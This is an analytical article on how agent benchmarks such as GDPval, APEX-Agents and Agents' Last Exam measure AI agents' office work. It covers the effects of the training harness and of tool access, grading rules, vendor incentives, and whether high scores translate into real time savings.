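Agents in all these studies did better when they learned to take more steps. After training in CoreCraft, GLM 4.6 went from 28 to 33 turns per task on Toolathlon. The WorkGenesis model went from 25 to 45 turns on GDPval and from 41 to 89 on JobBench. When the WorkForge team trained on 1,000 traces of 41 to 60 turns, the score on Agents' Last Exam was 17.5, compared with 13.3 for 1,000 traces of at most 20 turns.

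Opening more files and checking the result before handing it in are useful habits in almost any software, which would help explain how practice in a computer shop could improve an agent's work on unrelated applications. But these habits can't be the whole explanation, because on APEX-Agents the WorkGenesis model's pass rate nearly doubled even though it took only 45 turns per task instead of 41.

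### The harness changes the score

Some of what a model learns applies only to the harness it trained in. The WorkForge team trained one model on 8,000 traces from Claude Code and another on 8,000 from OpenClaw, a different harness, then tested both in Claude Code on Agents' Last Exam. The untrained model scored 11.4, the model trained on OpenClaw traces scored 16.1, and the model trained on Claude Code traces scored 24.2. Training on OpenClaw traces therefore produced a little over a third of the gain from training on Claude Code traces.

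Better traces can't explain this, because the order reversed on WildClawBench, a test of long tasks that the team ran in OpenClaw. The model trained on OpenClaw traces led by 6.2 points there and by 2.7 on APEX-Agents, whose own harness was new to both models. A company that buys training data made in one harness and runs its agent in another may therefore lose much of the benefit.

The harness also matters when no model is being trained. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models on TheAgentCompany and APEX-Agents with three ways to act. With *named tools*, the agent can only call actions from a fixed list, such as sending a message or reading a spreadsheet. With a *command line* (bash), it can run any program. In a third, intermediate setup, the agent can write programs, but these may only call the named tools. The table shows the share of tasks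 each model fully solved.

| What the agent can use | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named tools | 24.1% | 25.3% | 24.2% | 23.3% |
| Programs that call named tools | 29.9% | 24.1% | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Command line | 50.6% | 47.7% | 30.0% | 28.3% |

On TheAgentCompany, giving either model a command line roughly doubled its pass rate, while swapping one model for the other never changed the rate by more than six points. The command line was also cheaper, because one command can search a folder, filter the results and save them, while each named tool does one thing and returns its output for the model to read. Opus 4.8 cost $1.20 per task with named tools and $0.37 with the command line.

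The size of this difference may depend on the tools. TheAgentCompany has no named tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 themselves, and models might have scored higher with a better set. On APEX-Agents, which comes with its own tools, the command line gained only 5 to 6 points. The researchers' own explanation is that a command line helps more with programming and moving between applications than with professional analysis. Most of them work at Microsoft, which sells a product that uses a command-line agent.

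Many employers won't let an agent run any program it likes on their systems. A bank that permits only approved actions would need the results for agents limited to named tools, even if a vendor advertises the score for an agent given a command line. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, avoids some of this confusion between setups by giving scores both for a plain harness and for a system in which several agents divide the work.

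### One model, three very different scores

The WorkForge team also tested other companies' models. These are its own runs, with one attempt per task, and not official results.

| Model | GDPval, partial credit | APEX-Agents, partial credit | APEX-Agents, pass rate | Agents' Last Exam, partial credit | Agents' Last Exam, pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.0 | 58.5 | 42.7% | 48.3 | 26.7% |
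| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.1 | 51.8 | 37.5% | 48.3 | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.1 | 46.2 | 34.0% | 46.2 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 86.1 | 51.1 | 36.9% | 46.9 | 25.7% |

A reader might conclude from the GDPval column alone that Claude Opus 5 can do nine-tenths of office work, but from the last column that it can do only about a quarter. Stricter grading accounts for about a third of the gap between GDPval and both APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam. The gap between GDPval and the APEX-Agents pass rate is 48 points. It shrinks to 32.5 with partial credit on both tests, so the stricter rule accounts for about 16 points. For Agents' Last Exam, the rule accounts for 22 of 64 points.

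Harder tasks don't account for all of the remaining two-thirds. GDPval's rubrics average about 44 criteria per task, and most check whether the deliverable contains particular content. APEX-Agents has about four per task, all about the answer itself. An agent that gets the main figure wrong can still collect most of the points on a GDPval task, but may get none on an APEX-Agents task. If Opus 5 met each of 44 criteria 91 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in less than 2 per cent of attempts. Its misses surely cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but GDPval might no longer look like the easy test under an all-or-nothing rule. Somebody would have to grade the same deliverables both ways to separate the effect of the rule from the difficulty of the tasks.

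GDPval's partial credit also hides differences between strong models. Zhu, Liu and colleagues report both a rubric score and an *Elo rating*, which comes from comparing pairs of deliverables. They took ratings from the testing company Artificial Analysis as of 4 August 2026 where it had already rated a model, and calculated the others. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated Δ points higher should win this share of comparisons:

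$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.5 score 91.5 and 90.5 on the rubric, but their ratings, 1739 and 1491, are 248 points apart, so Qwen3.8-Max should beat GPT-5.5 about 81 per cent of the time. A rubric that mostly checks for required content can't show much difference between two models that both include nearly all of it.

Even on a single benchmark, results from different teams are hard to compare. Opus 4.8 passed 34.0 per cent of APEX-Agents tasks in the WorkForge team's run, but between 22.3 and 30.0 per cent in Mak and colleagues' runs, depending on what it could use. The two teams also set up the environment and the judge differently. If one vendor reports 30 per cent for its model and another reports 35, differences in how the models were tested may account for the whole gap.

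Within one team's runs, the tests agree much better about which models are stronger. For the 13 large models in the WorkForge paper, GDPval scores have a rank correlation of 0.93 with APEX-Agents pass rates and 0.89 with Agents' Last Exam pass rates, where 1 would mean an identical order. A model's rank on one simulated test predicts its rank on another fairly well, but not how much of the work it will finish. The correlations are high partly because the list includes some much weaker models. Among the four models in the table, Gemini 3.7 Flash is last on GDPval but ahead of Opus 4.8 on both other tests.

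### Does a high score predict useful work?

Test makers can bring a test closer to real work by taking its tasks from real projects. Halluminate, which sells training environments for finance, did this in August 2026 with a test of 88 tasks based on anonymised company acquisitions. People who work on such deals wrote and reviewed the tasks. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51 per cent, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

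In one task, the agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms of the deal had changed, so the agent had to find and apply the latest instructions while leaving the other clauses unchanged. Across the test, agents left out necessary changes, used the wrong method of analysis or relied on outdated figures. Relying on an outdated figure is a particularly plausible mistake in a real deal, because the document containing it may look sound.

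The 51 per cent figure comes from Halluminate, which finds what models do badly and sells environments for practising it, so a low score helps its sales. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that four top US labs are customers. The company graded each model in two harnesses and presented the results in three ways, so a buyer can't tell from the single average how many of the 88 jobs an agent finished without a serious mistake.

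Evidence from companies that already use agents would be more convincing. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, who named reliability as their main difficulty. The survey found that 68 per cent of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Simulated tasks run much longer, with nobody checking the work along the way. An average WorkForge attempt takes about 32 steps, and the WorkGenesis model took 89 turns on an average JobBench task.

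The survey is consistent with the low pass rates on long tasks, since employers have good reason to closely watch agents that fail more than half the time. But it doesn't show that agents with higher scores in simulation do better in a company. Some employers may require a person to approve each payment however good the agent is. The survey is also from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. A stronger test would give several agents the same paid freelance jobs, let the clients decide whether to accept the work, and compare the acceptance rates with the agents' scores in simulation.

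Whether an agent saves time also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an expert needs *T* hours to do a task and *c* hours to check the agent's version, and redoes it from scratch if the agent failed. With a pass rate of *p*, the expert spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours on average, so the agent saves time only if

$$c < pT$$

The experts behind APEX-Agents estimate that its average task takes 1.8 hours. At Opus 5's pass rate of 42.7 per cent, the agent saves the expert time only if checking its work takes less than about 46 minutes per task. Checking should be that quick when the answer is a single ratio and the formula is in a spreadsheet. For a credit memo on a bakery, the expert may have to reread the accounts, which is a good part of the original job.

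This calculation assumes that the expert notices every failure. If she accepts all the good work but misses one failure in ten, she will accept about 43 good pieces and 6 bad ones from every 100 attempts, so about one in eight of the pieces she sends on will be wrong.
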